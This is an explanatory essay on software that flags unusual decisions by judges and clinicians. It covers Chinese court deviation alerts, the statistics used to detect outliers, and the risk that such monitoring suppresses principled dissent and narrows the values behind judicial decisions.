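# AI monitoring of human decision-makers as a pathway to value homogenization

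## What it means to monitor decisions for departures from the norm

Monitoring human decision-makers means checking the decisions of judges, officials or referees against an expected result and flagging those that differ. Supervisors did this with paper files and statistics long before AI, and some courts now have software that checks individual draft judgments in this way. Monitoring can catch mistakes, favouritism and corruption. It may also discourage people who have good reasons to decide differently, which over decades could narrow the range of values on which courts and agencies act.

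Suppose a judge drafts an eighteen-month sentence for a theft because of something in the case file, although comparable thefts get about three years. Before the judgment is issued, the court's software compares the draft with a predicted sentence, finds the gap too large and sends an alert. The judge must then justify the eighteen months to a superior or change the sentence. This procedure exists in China. The Blavatnik School of Government's country profile *China* describes a platform at the High People's Court of Jiangsu province that draws on the case file, compares the actual sentence with a predicted one and issues a warning when the difference passes a fixed threshold. Luo (2026), in *Algorithmic Control and Judicial Conformity*, reports from fieldwork and court documents that Chinese judges who trigger such alerts must justify themselves to the court's leadership before they can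 proceed. Luo's evidence is qualitative and does not measure how many sentences change as a result.

### Advising, deciding and monitoring

Advisory software informs the judge before the decision. With one Chinese tool for drunk-driving cases, the judge selects the relevant factors, such as blood alcohol level and the damage done, and sees the average sentence in similar past cases. The judge is free to disregard this advice, but doing so can be hard. *When Algorithms Meet Justice* (2026), from the European Chinese Law Research Hub, summarizes research on Shanghai prosecutors in which judges accepted 75.8% of prosecutors' sentencing recommendations made with AI support and 65.6% of those made without it. The researchers also found that prosecutors who saw the AI's number first had great difficulty moving away from it, even when the case seemed to call for that.

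Software that makes decisions removes the human, at least at first. *"Cyborg Justice" and the Risk of Technological-Legal Lock-In* (Crootof, 2019) describes a tiered design in which an algorithm decides first and a party can then appeal to a human judge. Margaret Satterthwaite, the UN Special Rapporteur on the independence of judges and lawyers, notes in *Artificial intelligence in judicial systems* (2025) that some states have begun using or considering automated decisions, supervised by a judge, for high-volume matters such as air passengers' complaints.

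Monitoring leaves the decision with the human and checks it, either at the draft stage or afterwards. China's highest court endorsed this use in its *Opinions on Regulating and Strengthening the Applications of Artificial Intelligence* (2022). It said courts should support tools that offer judges similar cases and tools that warn of deviation from the usual standards, but that AI may never decide in a judge's place, however far the technology advances. The court's president, Zhang Jun, warned in March 2026 that relying on algorithms risks compromising judicial fairness, according to Caixin's *Two Sessions* (2026).

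Requiring a human to decide does little about monitoring, because a monitored judge already meets that requirement. The judge still signs the decision, gives the reasons and bears the liability, but monitoring makes one of the options harder to choose. A judge who drafts a three-year sentence can move on to the next file, while one who drafts eighteen months has to explain it in writing, wait for a superior to read the explanation, and may get a reputation for being difficult. The Supreme People's Court also gives users the right to stop using an AI tool whenever they like, but the user of an alert is arguably the supervisor who receives it, in which case the right doesn't protect the judge.

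Satterthwaite relays a warning from the UN Secretary-General that judges may face reprisals for deviating from automated recommendations, and one from UNESCO that judges may start justifying why they did not follow the system instead of explaining why they decided as they did. Both warnings concern recommendations, but they seem to apply more strongly to alerts, which are designed to bring departures to somebody's attention. Recommendations and alerts also overlap in practice. The Jiangsu platform has one module that helps with sentencing and another that warns of deviation, so the same software can be used to advise a judge and then to monitor the judge's decision.

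A supervisor can monitor decisions without AI, using a table of each official's approval rates, and much of the evidence on how monitored people behave comes from statistical oversight of this kind. AI makes it easy to compare every draft decision with thousands of earlier cases before the decision takes effect.

### The vocabulary

The *reference norm* is the expected decision, or range of decisions, used for comparison with the actual one. For the thief it is three years, or perhaps anything from thirty to forty-two months. A *departure* is any decision that differs from the reference norm, so the eighteen-month sentence is a departure whether it is wise or careless. A *deviation flag* is an alert that a departure exceeds a set amount.

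The judge may have departed from the norm for reasons unrelated to the thief. *Noise* is unwanted variation between decisions in cases that courts should decide alike. For example, the same judge would have given three years a week earlier, in a worse mood. Tamez and Symons, in *Artificial Intelligence and the Dignity of the Judiciary*, list moods and personal experiences among the things that make a judge's decisions inconsistent.

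*Bias* is error that leans consistently in one direction. *The Challenges of Artificial Judicial Decision-Making for Liberal Democracy* (Winter, 2022) takes an example from the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's work on bail. Judges give too much weight to the current charge, so they treat high-risk defendants as low-risk when the charge is minor and low-risk defendants as high-risk when it is serious. If nearly every judge makes this mistake, a system that compares judges only with one another will miss it and flag the rare judge who avoids it.

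Courts do not all use the word "bias" in this statistical sense. *Same Words, Different Worlds* (Lim and Akdemir, 2026) finds that common law courts treat bias as a threat to individual rights, while Chinese courts treat it as a threat to social harmony. Two court systems that both promise to monitor for bias could therefore look for different things.

*Principled dissent* is a departure within the decision-maker's legal discretion, made for a reason that the person would state and would apply to similar cases. A Chinese judge named Wan may have dissented in this way by ruling leniently in the drunk-driving case of a motorcyclist who seemed to pose minimal danger and had shown genuine remorse. Caixin's *In Depth* (2025) recounts that the ruling drew renewed attention in 2024, after China's top legal bodies had introduced guidelines that allowed more leniency in certain drunk-driving cases,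 and that many people praised it as "the most compassionate verdict". The ruling was fully principled only if Wan would have applied the same reasoning to similar defendants, which one verdict cannot show. Principled dissent can also be harsh, as when a judge adds six months to every repeat thief's sentence and explains why, and it can be wrong.

*Pluralism* is the coexistence of different moral views, or of institutions that decide by different standards. A court has moral pluralism if some judges sentence to rehabilitate offenders and others sentence to give them what they deserve. Two provinces that punish the same theft by different standards have institutional pluralism. *Value homogenization* is a lasting fall in the variety of values behind decisions. It would happen in that court if the rehabilitative judges gave in or retired, and twenty years later every sentence was based only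 on what offenders deserve. Satterthwaite has something like this in mind when she objects to theories of justice being "overturned or imposed through stealth or accident" by a tool that looks neutral.

*Lock-in* is a state in which a set of values or rules has become very hard to change for a very long time. An example would be a sentencing code that no later legislature could amend. Crootof uses the term for something milder. She argues that translating rules into algorithms gives them a new kind of permanence, which adds a barrier to legal change. Law has many such barriers and still changes, so lock-in in the strong sense requires far more than one of them.

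### The claim in five links

The argument that monitoring could end in a permanent loss of values is a chain, in which each link needs the ones before it.

1. *Software flags departures.* The court needs a reference norm that software can compute, a way of finding cases that really are similar, and somebody who receives the alert. Similarity is the difficult part. Chinese judges complained to Meng Yu and Guodong Du, who wrote The Diplomat's *Why Are Chinese Courts Turning to AI?* (2019), that the "similar" cases their systems offered were not similar enough to be of use. Software has improved a great deal since then, but a norm built on poor matches would still flag the wrong people.

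2. *Flagged people conform.* The alert has to cost the judge something, in work, delay or career prospects, and the cost has to exceed what the departure is worth to that judge. Luo thinks the duty to justify creates a presumption against independent reasoning. If superiors wave most explanations through, the presumption is weak. If judges learn where the threshold lies and draft just inside it, conformity will be greater than the count of alerts suggests.

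3. *Some of what disappears is principled dissent.* If judges withdrew only their slips, monitoring would be doing exactly what its designers hoped. There is some reason to expect that, since a judge who has slipped has nothing to defend and a dissenter has an argument ready. But the explanation takes just as long to write either way, and a judge with a decent reason and a full docket may decide that this defendant is not worth the trouble. What matters is the mix: of a hundred departures that judges withdraw, how many had a reason behind them?

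4. *The software then computes the norm from conforming decisions.* This requires a norm that someone refreshes with recent decisions, including monitored ones. Say eight judges give 36 months for a certain theft and two give 18, so that the average is 32.4. The two dissenters grow tired of alerts and move to 27. The average rises to 34.2, and a judge who now gives 18 months stands further from the norm than before, though nobody has changed their mind about theft. A norm that a legislature fixes by statute would not drift in this way.

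5. *Nothing later reopens it.* Appeal courts, legislators, newly appointed judges and public campaigns would all have to fail to restore what the court had lost, and go on failing for decades. This is much the most demanding condition. The Chinese drunk-driving guidelines are a small example of the opposite, since the authorities themselves loosened a standard.

The whole sequence can't be more likely than its least likely step. If each of the five steps has an 80% chance of happening, given the ones before it, the chance of all five is about one in three. But the early steps matter even if the later ones never happen. If a judge sentences a thief to three years instead of eighteen months to avoid writing a memorandum, the thief serves an extra eighteen months whatever later happens to the norm.

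### The case for consistency

Theft also illustrates the case for monitoring. Two thieves steal the same things in the same circumstances, but one serves eighteen months and the other three years because different judges sentenced them. If the law allows both sentences, an appeal court looking at either case may find nothing wrong. Only a comparison across cases reveals the difference, which the person serving the longer sentence experiences as arbitrary power. The demand that like cases have like outcomes is among the oldest and most widely shared in law.

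People who worry about AI in courts accept much of this. Tamez and Symons, who write about the damage AI may do to the standing of judges, grant that AI may limit bias and noise. Satterthwaite criticizes Chinese tools that reward conformity with a model's output, but she sees promise in another form of monitoring, auditing sentencing patterns for racial disparities, provided that the judiciary governs the audit.

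The effect of monitoring also depends on what it replaces. China Justice Observer explains that China's constitution gives independence to the court, not the individual judge, and that court leaders reviewed draft judgments long before software did. A judge whose superior used to read every draft may have more freedom under a system that flags only the unusual ones. Lim and Akdemir point out that even the convergence of AI outputs can count as good or bad, depending on what one expects of a court.

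Ordinary human judgment can also cause a lot of avoidable harm. Winter reports a study in which Jon Kleinberg and colleagues trained an algorithm on the records of 758,027 defendants arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013, then simulated its bail decisions. At the same crime rate as under the judges' decisions, the algorithm would have jailed 40.8% fewer African Americans and 44.6% fewer Hispanics. The simulated algorithm made the decisions itself rather than monitoring judges, so the study supports monitoring only indirectly. But it suggests that a good reference norm would be based on what happened after defendants were released. Such a norm could reveal that judges give too much weight to the current charge, which a norm based on their colleagues' habits would hide.

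More consistency does not necessarily mean fewer values, because the spread of outcomes and the variety of values are different quantities. If a court's judges all hold the same view of punishment but sentence erratically, their sentences will still vary widely. For identical cases, the variance of sentences is the variance between the judges' own settled standards plus the average variance of each judge around that standard. Suppose half the judges settle on 18 months and half on 36 because they disagree about what prison is for, and each judge's sentences vary around their own standard with a standard deviation of 8 months. The standard deviation of all their sentences is about 12 months. If each judge always kept to their own standard, it would fall to 9 months. The court would be about a quarter more consistent, and both views of prison would remain and be easier to see.

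A shared rule can also combine several values. A sentencing guideline that takes months off for remorse and adds them for harm weighs mercy against desert, and every judge can apply it the same way. Winter argues that algorithms make such trade-offs visible, so citizens can debate how much detention they will accept for how much safety. He adds that AI could follow changing social norms better than judges do, since judges learn about them from a narrow circle of people and media. These are claims about what is possible, since somebody still has to choose to update the system. Winter also fears that advanced judicial AI would deprive courts of their independence.

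A flag that measures only distance from the norm cannot separate consistent, reasoned differences between judges from arbitrary ones. It treats a judge who always gives 18 months in similar cases, and can explain why, the same as a judge who gave 18 months on a whim. Distinguishing them requires a record of how each judge has decided such cases over time and a superior who reads the reasons.

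## How software decides that a decision is unusual

Software needs a norm for the particular case before it can measure how far a decision departs from it. Rarity alone is a poor guide. The University of Pittsburgh's *Outlier-based clinical monitoring and alerting*, which describes a long-running project on hospital errors, notes that searching for unusual records tends to turn up patients with rare diseases, whose treatment may be correct. The researchers wanted to find treatment that is unusual for patients with the same condition. The same problem arises in sentencing, since a twenty-year sentence is rare overall but ordinary for murder.

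### From past cases to an alert

Suppose a judge sentences a burglar to 10 months (all figures here are invented). To check the sentence, the court chooses a set of past decisions, say 5,000 burglary sentences from the last five years. It records features of each case, such as the value of the stolen goods, the burglar's earlier convictions and whether anyone was at home. The court's analysts then fit a statistical model to these cases to predict a sentence from the features. For this burglar, the model predicts 24 months.

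The next step is to measure the gap. Fourteen months is a lot for shoplifting and not much for manslaughter, so the software divides the gap by the residual standard deviation, which expresses how far past sentences typically lay from the model's predictions. The result is the standardized residual:

z = (y − ŷ) / s

Here y is the actual sentence, ŷ the predicted one and s the residual standard deviation. If s is 6 months, z = (10 − 24) / 6 = −2.33. With a threshold of two standard deviations, the software flags the sentence. The judge could have given anything from 12 to 36 months without being flagged.

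A threshold of two mostly sets the number of alerts rather than identifying mistakes. If the gaps follow a bell curve, about 4.6% of sentences will be more than two standard deviations from the prediction, whether the judges are careful or careless, because s is calculated from their own past decisions. A court that passes 10,000 sentences a year would get about 460 alerts. Raising the threshold to three would cut that to about 27.

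Other decisions are yes or no, such as whether to grant asylum. For these the software estimates how probable the chosen answer was and raises a flag when

1 − P(y | x) > t

where P(y | x) is the predicted probability of the decision y for a case with the features x, and t is the threshold. Say the model gives an applicant a 4% chance of asylum and the judge grants it. The score is 0.96, which exceeds a threshold of 0.95. A refusal would have scored 0.04. If the model puts the chance at 50%, neither answer can trigger an alert, so at this threshold the software only ever questions decisions on which earlier judges almost all agreed. Even there an alert is weak evidence of error. If the 4% is accurate, about four in every hundred such applicants normally do get asylum.

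Finally, the software sends the alert to someone. In the Chinese courts that Luo studied, a judge who triggers an alert has to answer to the court's leadership. ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Real-time NOMA Evaluation* describes a gentler arrangement in the intensive care units of two Pittsburgh hospitals. A clinician reads each alert alongside the patient's record and contacts the treating team only if the alert seems relevant. The treating clinician does not have to act on it. According to the trial's registration on Syfrah (2025), the reviewers read about 30 alerts per unit per day and pass on about five. The trial is due to run until June 2027 and will compare how often clinicians act when they receive an alert with how often they act when the researchers withhold it.

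### A test in hospitals

Medicine suited an early test of the method because specialists can read a patient's file and judge whether an alert was worth raising. Hauskrecht, Batal and colleagues (2013), in *Outlier detection for patient monitoring and alerting*, used the records of 4,486 heart-surgery patients from a teaching hospital in the Pittsburgh area. They built their models on patients from 2002 to 2004 and looked for unusual decisions among patients from 2005 and 2006. The software divided each record at 8 a.m. each day, summarized the patient's condition in thousands of features, and predicted whether doctors would order each laboratory test and drug in the next 24 hours. It scored decisions with the yes-or-no formula above. A decision got a high alert score only if it was improbable given the patient's condition beforehand and still improbable a day later.

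The researchers picked 222 of 4,870 candidate alerts, favouring the stronger ones, and showed each to three of 15 physicians. At least two of the three found the alert useful in 121 cases, or 55%. The share rose from 25% for the weakest alerts to 66% for the strongest. One useful alert concerned a patient who had taken a thyroid drug before surgery. The hospital ordered the drug for a week, but the patient stayed longer and nobody renewed the order.

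Two other evaluations produced similar figures. Hauskrecht, Visweswaran and colleagues (2022), in *Data-driven identification of unusual clinical actions in the ICU*, used data from 24,658 intensive-care stays and had 16 physicians review 400 alerts, of which 52% were correct. They set the threshold by deciding how many alerts to allow. For example, if doctors normally prescribe aspirin for 40% of patients, a multiplier of 0.05 allows aspirin alerts at a rate of 2%. *Better medicine through machine learning* reports on MedAware, a commercial system that flags improbable prescriptions. Reviewers found three-quarters of its alerts valid according to the patients' charts and three-quarters of those clinically useful, or 56% of all alerts.

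A little over half of such alerts seem to be worth a doctor's time. That is a decent result, given that doctors override between 49% and 96% of alerts from various drug safety systems, according to the literature that Hauskrecht and colleagues cite. But the reviewers looked only at decisions that had triggered an alert, so the studies didn't measure how many errors the software missed. The reviewers also disagreed with one another. In the heart-surgery study, two physicians reading the same alert gave the same answer between 59% and 80% of the time, depending on the group. A panel of judges reviewing flagged sentences would probably agree less, because doctors on a ward mostly want the same thing for the patient, while judges may disagree about the purpose of a sentence.

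### One decision or a whole record

Software can also compare a person's overall record with those of colleagues, which can catch people whom checks on single decisions miss. A judge who gives every burglar exactly six months less than the model predicts has a standardized residual of −1 each time and never triggers an alert on a single sentence. Over 100 cases the judge's average gap is still six months, but chance would typically move an average of 100 sentences by only 0.6 months (6 / √100), so the judge's whole record is ten standard deviations from the norm. A careless judge whose mistakes cancel out may have an unremarkable average. Checks on whole records are therefore especially good at finding people who consistently depart from the norm, and dissent is principled partly because it is consistent.

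Overall rates can hide disagreement too. Auerbach and Sobel (2026) point out in *Measuring Public Institutions and their Agents* that two asylum judges who each grant half of their claims may agree on every case or on none. They would agree on none if one judge believed exactly the applicants whom the other disbelieved.

Small samples can also make a judge look unusual by chance. Suppose a court grants 40% of asylum claims and each judge has heard 40 cases. Chance alone gives a judge's grant rate a standard deviation of √(0.4 × 0.6 / 40), or 7.7 percentage points. Even if all the judges applied the same standard, about one in twenty would have a grant rate below 25% or above 55%. With 400 cases each, the same share would fall below 35% or above 45%. *Shrinkage estimation of rate statistics* (Holsbø and Perduca, 2018) describes how public and private funders overlooked this effect and spent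 heavily on small schools because many of the best schools were small. Small schools were also over-represented among the worst, because their results vary more.

Ranking people makes this worse. Medicare, the US public health insurer for older people, flags prescribers who fall in the top quarter for their specialty and state, according to *A Multi-Indicator Concentration Index for Primary-Care Reimbursement Analytics*. Such a rule always flags someone, even in a state where every doctor prescribes sensibly.

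#### Adjusting for the cases

Judges also hear different mixes of cases. If a court grants 70% of strong claims and 20% of weak ones, a judge who follows this pattern with 80 strong and 20 weak claims will grant 60% overall. A colleague with the opposite mix will grant 30%. Their raw rates differ by 30 points even though they would decide every case the same way.

Random assignment of cases helps, and *Leniency Designs* (2025) notes that it is common, either by policy or through the accidents of shift rotas. It doesn't solve the problem entirely. Some immigration judges are more likely to get cases with minors, and two judges who served in different years could never have heard the same case. Auerbach and Sobel therefore compare a judge only with colleagues who could have received the same file:

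D = average, over the judge's own cases, of P(this judge grants) − P(an eligible colleague grants)

Both probabilities depend on the recorded features of the case. Auerbach and Sobel treat a colleague as eligible if he or she was due in court on the day of the first hearing. Applying this to US asylum claims filed between 2007 and 2014, they found limited disparity between judges, whereas earlier studies of grant rates had reported very large differences. Part of the contrast may come from how they count the roughly 60% of applications that ended with neither a grant nor a denial, for example because the applicant withdrew. Auerbach and Sobel count all of these as "not granted". This is defensible, since applicants may withdraw because of the judge assigned to them, but it also means that judges can appear to agree on claims that none of them decided.

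No adjustment captures every difference between cases, which becomes a problem when there are many of them. With 10,000 cases, chance variation shrinks to half a percentage point, so a trivial difference in case mix can make a judge an outlier. REF's *Methods for Comparing Clinical Outcomes across Institutions*, a summary of work by the statistician David Spiegelhalter, describes a remedy from hospital comparisons, which is to use limits that stop narrowing once the volume is high, to allow for what the adjustment leaves out.

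#### Regression to the mean

Suppose a judge granted only 8 of 40 claims, or 20%, in a court that grants 40% on average. The gap probably reflects both the judge's standards and a run of weak claims. That run is unlikely to repeat next year, so the judge's rate will probably rise even if the judge changes nothing. Statisticians call this regression to the mean.

The usual correction is shrinkage, which pulls a noisy rate towards the average. Hull and Kolesár (2026), in *Shrink Responsibly*, a review of its uses in economics, give the formula:

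best estimate = λ × observed rate + (1 − λ) × average rate

λ = true variance / (true variance + chance variance)

The true variance is how much the judges' grant rates would still vary if each judge heard an unlimited number of cases. Suppose their real grant rates have a standard deviation of 8 points. For the judge with 40 cases, λ is 64 / (64 + 60), or 0.52, and the best estimate of the judge's real rate is about 30%. If the judge had granted 20% of 400 claims, λ would be 0.91 and the estimate about 22%.

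The first judge's grant rate would be expected to rise from 20% to 30% even without a warning. A supervisor who warned the judge may still conclude that the warning worked. To show that flagging makes people conform, a study needs a comparison group of unflagged people who were equally far from the average.

Shrinkage improves the estimates on average but makes them worse for people who are truly unusual. Hull and Kolesár show that the raw figure is more accurate once someone's true distance from the average exceeds √(2 + chance variance / true variance) standard deviations. For judges with 40 cases in this example, that is about 14 points. A judge whose settled standards lead to a 20% grant rate is 20 points from the average, so the formula will tend to make this judge look more ordinary than he or she is. A dissenter might welcome this error, which shrinks as the judge hears more cases.

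### Similar cases, predictions and written reasons

The burglary example used statistical prediction, which draws on all 5,000 past cases. A simpler method retrieves the twenty past burglaries most like the new one and uses the range of their sentences as the reference norm. A judge can read those twenty judgments and explain why this burglar is different, which is much easier than disputing a model's coefficients. But twenty cases are a small sample, and even the closest ones may not be very similar to the new case. The Chinese judges who found their "similar" cases useless made this second complaint.

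Both variants need somebody to turn a case into features. A language model can do this from the judgment, for example by noting whether the judge mentioned remorse. It can also assess the reasoning, and research from 2025 and 2026 has begun to test how well. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) tested models on the qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which hears disputes over public contracts. On the written judgment, GPT-4.1 scored 37 out of 100, Claude 30 and the Polish model Bielik 8. The human examiners warned that the text "looks legitimate until you read it carefully". Far stronger models have come out since, so the scores mainly reflect what models could do that year.

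*Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) used Claude Opus 4.7, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT 5.5 to grade the reasoning that models had produced on cases from the European Court of Human Rights. They marked each step separately, such as whether the interference with a right was lawful and whether it was proportionate. In a case about printouts and photocopies sent to a Turkish prisoner, both models tested got a low mark for proportionality. The court had accepted that checking large numbers of photocopies would overburden the prison staff.

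Both studies concern text written by machines, but the step-by-step procedure would work just as well on a human judge's reasons and would make them much cheaper to monitor. If a superior needs 20 minutes to read a judgment and check its reasoning, 50,000 judgments take about 16,700 hours, which is a year's work for nine or ten people. A language model could read them for perhaps a few cents each.

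A language model could also monitor judges' reasons, which the formulas miss. Two judges might each give a burglar the predicted 24 months, one to deter others and the other because the prison's training course lasts two years. Both sentences have a residual of zero, but the model could sort the judgments by reason and flag uncommon ones. The court could use this to protect dissent, by letting an unusual sentence such as 10 months stand if the judgment explains it and querying only those given without a reason. Or it could use the same software to find judges who hold unusual values even though their sentences are normal.

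### Where the method goes wrong

The most obvious failures occur when the data lack facts that the human saw. One of the alerts in the heart-surgery study recommended that doctors continue heparin, a drug that prevents blood clots, for a patient two days after an operation. That would normally have been right, but this patient was back in surgery with persistent bleeding, which was recorded only in the written progress notes. MedAware's alerts had a similar weakness at two medical centres in Boston. According to *Partnerships to advance patient safety and address preventable harm*, 92% of a sample of alerts were accurate based on the structured data, but only 79.7% were clinically valid.

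Courts probably lose more information this way than hospitals do. Auerbach and Sobel observe that the recorded features of an asylum case rarely capture the weight of the evidence an applicant presents. Language models that read the whole file should help with cases like the heparin one, but they can't recover what nobody wrote down, such as how a witness behaved under questioning.

The record of past decisions may itself be biased. Auerbach and Sobel call comparison with one's peers a community standard and note that it misses any fault all the peers share. If every judge in a court has disbelieved applicants from a certain country, the model will predict refusal and flag a judge who later believes one. The alternative is a gold standard, which compares judges' answers on the same test cases with the correct answers. But judges may behave better in a test than in court, and many sentencing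 decisions have no answer that everybody would accept as correct.

Rare cases are difficult because the software has little to compare them with. Hauskrecht and colleagues excluded tests and drugs that fewer than 20 patients had received, then dropped every model that predicted poorly, which removed about 40% of the models for missing laboratory tests. Their software therefore did not evaluate those decisions. A court that wants full coverage may set looser limits, and the software will then produce a number for any case. Suppose the burglar had broken in to recover his own property from a former partner. The model still predicts 24 months, and the software divides the gap between the actual sentence and that prediction by 6, a figure that comes from ordinary burglaries. If predictions for such odd cases are typically wrong by 15 months, z should be −0.93, and there is no reason for an alert.

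Choosing features is also partly a moral decision. Imagine instead that the burglar is the only parent of two small children and that the judge gave 10 months for that reason. If the data do not record children, the judge gets an alert. Suppose the court adds this information, and past judges took about 10 months off for single parents. The prediction falls to 14 months, z becomes −0.67 and the alert disappears. But if most past judges gave children no weight, the prediction stays near 24 months and the judge still gets the alert, even if the judgment carefully explains the reason.

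Whether to include the place of the trial is a similar question on a larger scale. *The Judge Variable* (2025) describes LInCo, a measure of inconsistency that researchers applied to Chinese criminal cases. They trained a separate model, or "virtual judge", on each province's past judgments, gave all the models the same cases and averaged the differences between the predicted sentences. The researchers used those differences to test equality before the law. A monitoring system that includes the province as a feature would not flag them, because it would predict lenient sentences for judges in a lenient province. If the court leaves the province out, the system would repeatedly flag the same judges as too lenient. The data can show how much sentences differ between two provinces, but somebody has to decide whether the same burglary should carry the same prison term in both.

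## Systems that flag unusual judgments in Chinese and Kazakh courts

Formally, China lets its provinces keep different standards. Rules from 2020 tell judges who look for similar cases to search the decisions of the Supreme People's Court and of courts in their own province. Jiang and Sun (2024), in *司法正义的区差规律* ("Regional Differences in Judicial Justice"), read this limit as the top court's admission that judgments differ between regions. Within each province, though, courts have spent years building software to make judges decide alike. Much less is known about a newer service in Kazakhstan that looks for anomalies in judgments.

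### How alerts replaced the superior's signature

Chinese judges once needed a superior's approval before they could issue a judgment. The Supreme People's Court abolished this requirement during the reforms of 2014 to 2017 because it exposed judges to improper interference. Whoever heard a case was then to decide it and be liable for the result. The Diplomat reports that some courts that dropped the requirement early ran into inconsistent judgments, so the top court wanted another way to supervise judges. It chose "similar judgments for similar cases", which required judges to search for comparable cases before ruling. If a judgment conflicted with an earlier one from the same court or a higher court, the court's president and the head of the judge's division were supposed to step in.

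They could do so only if they knew about the conflict, which software could find for them. *中国法院信息化发展报告* (2017), a report on technology in China's courts, already lists a "risk warning of trial deviation". By early 2019 some courts were trying out an "abnormal judgment warning" that went automatically to the judge's superiors, mainly in criminal cases.

The alerts also helped court leaders who had become afraid to supervise judges. *Automating Intervention in Chinese Justice* (Papagianneas, 2023) describes how, after the reform, these leaders had to record each intervention and worried that it would count as interference. Judges had more reason to resist because they were now liable for life for the quality of their cases. The research reviewed in the paper found that individual judges had gained considerable autonomy. An alert gives a hesitant court president a neutral-looking reason to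 intervene. Judges are therefore probably less free now than they were just after the reform, though they may have been even less free under the old approval system.

### What happens to a flagged draft

A judge might draft an eighteen-month sentence for a theft that usually gets three years. The review process described below combines the rules and platforms of several courts, and no single court necessarily follows all of it.

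The judge starts by searching for similar cases. Luo notes that court authorities, rather than the law, often define what counts as similar. Once there is a draft judgment, the Jiangsu platform calculates a "deviance ratio" from the predicted and actual sentences. The Blavatnik School of Government does not give the formula, the threshold or the number of warnings. If the ratio is the gap between the two sentences divided by the predicted sentence, it is 18/36 here, or 50%. Unlike the standardized residual, this ratio would not account for how much sentences for an offence normally vary.

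A warning may go to the judge, to the judge's superiors or to both. Shanghai seems to send warnings to both. A procurement document from the Shanghai High People's Court, *上海“数字法院”（二期）* ("Shanghai Digital Court, Phase Two"), specifies warnings inside the case-handling software, so that a judge sees the problem before the judgment goes out. The court's president, Jia Yu (2024), writes in *论数字法院* ("On Digital Courts") that the system also sends specific risks to court leaders, so that they can focus their reviews. A judge can easily dismiss an alert that nobody else sees, but needs an answer to one that the court's president has seen.

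According to Luo, some platforms also propose a "correction", so the judge can accept the software's figure instead of justifying the draft to the court's leadership.

National rules from November 2021 call for supervision of certain cases, including those that may conflict with an earlier decision of the same court or a higher one. According to Papagianneas, the rules allow a superior to ask for a report, read the file, attend the hearing, or ask the judge to reconsider and report back. It isn't clear that every case with a deviation alert falls into this group, but the rules also let superiors supervise other cases when they consider it necessary.

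If the judge's explanation does not persuade superiors, they are not supposed to rewrite the sentence themselves. They can send the case to a meeting of professional judges, whose advice is not binding, or to the adjudication committee, a higher decision-making body within the court. Rules in Yibin, a city in Sichuan province, also allow court leaders to replace the judge when necessary. A judge who knows this may settle for a sentence of three years instead of eighteen months, even though no one has overruled the shorter sentence.

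The Yibin platform also logs when a court leader ignores a flag or decides not to supervise. A similar platform in Jiangxi province requires the leader to choose a measure, and higher courts can use its data to assess both judges and leaders. This monitoring makes it riskier for a sympathetic superior to accept judges' explanations without scrutiny, which would otherwise be an easy way to protect dissent.

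Courts may use the platforms less strictly than their designers intended. According to Jiangxi's own report, some local courts have not used the platform diligently. The report also describes lower-court judges as reluctant to object when a higher court revised their decisions, although the platform let them reply, and higher-court judges as disliking it when they did. Both platforms screen mainly for politically or legally sensitive cases, such as mass disputes and gang crime, so most of their flags probably have nothing to do with unusual sentences.

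### Slips and discretion in Shanghai

By June 2024, according to Jia, Shanghai's courts had proposed more than 6,000 checks for the software to run, built 1,390 models and embedded over 320 of them in their systems. To make this possible, software had broken down 4.83 million judgments and other documents into more than 1.3 billion data points. Jia does not say how many alerts the checks produce.

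Many of the checks look for plain mistakes. Software can detect that a criminal court and a civil court have both ordered the same compensation, that a judge has overlooked an earlier drug conviction, or that a debtor who has paid is still under spending restrictions. Few judges would defend these mistakes, and the person affected benefits from the correction. Dozens of other models promote uniform application of the law in areas such as dangerous driving and the sale of counterfeit goods. In these areas, a judgment that departs from the usual pattern could easily reflect the judge's view of how much blame the defendant deserves.

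The courts found that clients of certain lawyers received suspended sentences far more often than normal, which could be a sign of bribery. The system now alerts court leaders to these lawyers' cases, and the leaders have to review them by a deadline. This is a reasonable response to a real risk, but a lawyer may also have a high rate because many of the clients are first offenders, or because the lawyer is good. Judges in these lawyers' later cases then know that leniency will get special attention.

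Jia writes that checking and responding to alerts has become part of a judge's daily work, but does not break down how many alerts question the judge's discretion and how many merely point out a slip. That breakdown would make it much easier to judge the danger to dissent.

### The view from inside the courts

In Luo's fieldwork, one provincial high court described a move "from person-watching-person to algorithm-watching-person". Judges at a court in Jiangsu complained of "multiple-choice justice", but they meant software that drafts whole judgments from templates, which Luo treats separately from deviation alerts. Luo concludes that the alerts discourage nuanced reasoning and that appeals become less meaningful when the original decision already has the algorithm's backing.

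This is decent evidence that some courts require judges to justify departures and that some judges find the technology confining. We can infer little from it about how common either is, because Luo's summary does not give the number of courts or interviews, or explain how Luo selected them. Papagianneas draws on official reports that describe the platforms in detail, but courts wrote them about projects that they considered successful, and Papagianneas acknowledges that the effects on judges' behaviour are unknown.

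It is also hard to tell how widespread the alerts are. In *China's court AI reaches every corner of justice system*, Chen quotes Xu Jianfeng, an official of the Supreme People's Court, as saying that the court's system "now connects to the desk of every working judge". That system also recommends laws and drafts documents, so a connected judge does not necessarily get deviation alerts. In *从经验理性到数字理性* ("From Experience-Based to Digital Rationality"), Xiao, Ji and Niu (2024), three judicial officials in Shanghai, recommended adding deviation warnings to platforms that suggest similar cases, so presumably many of those platforms did not have them yet.

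### Judges remain responsible

In its 2022 opinions, the Supreme People's Court insisted that AI has only an assisting role. Caixin reported that the court's president repeated this in the March 2026 work report, saying that only judges can bear judicial responsibility and that development should be steady and prudent. Another judge of the court, Liu Guixiang, had made a similar point in September 2025. The risks Liu named were bias, lack of transparency and privacy leaks (Yoo, 2025, *Chinese Supreme Court judge says AI efficient in assisting courts*).

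The rule's obvious advantage is that a court cannot blame the software for a bad sentence, but it may also give alerts more influence over judges. Suppose the thief who got eighteen months commits a robbery soon after release. The court's records show that the judge went ahead despite a warning. If the judge had imposed three years and that proved too harsh, the sentence would look like other judges' sentences and there would be no warning on file. A judge who is liable for life therefore has good reason to choose the typical sentence, even at the risk of its being too harsh.

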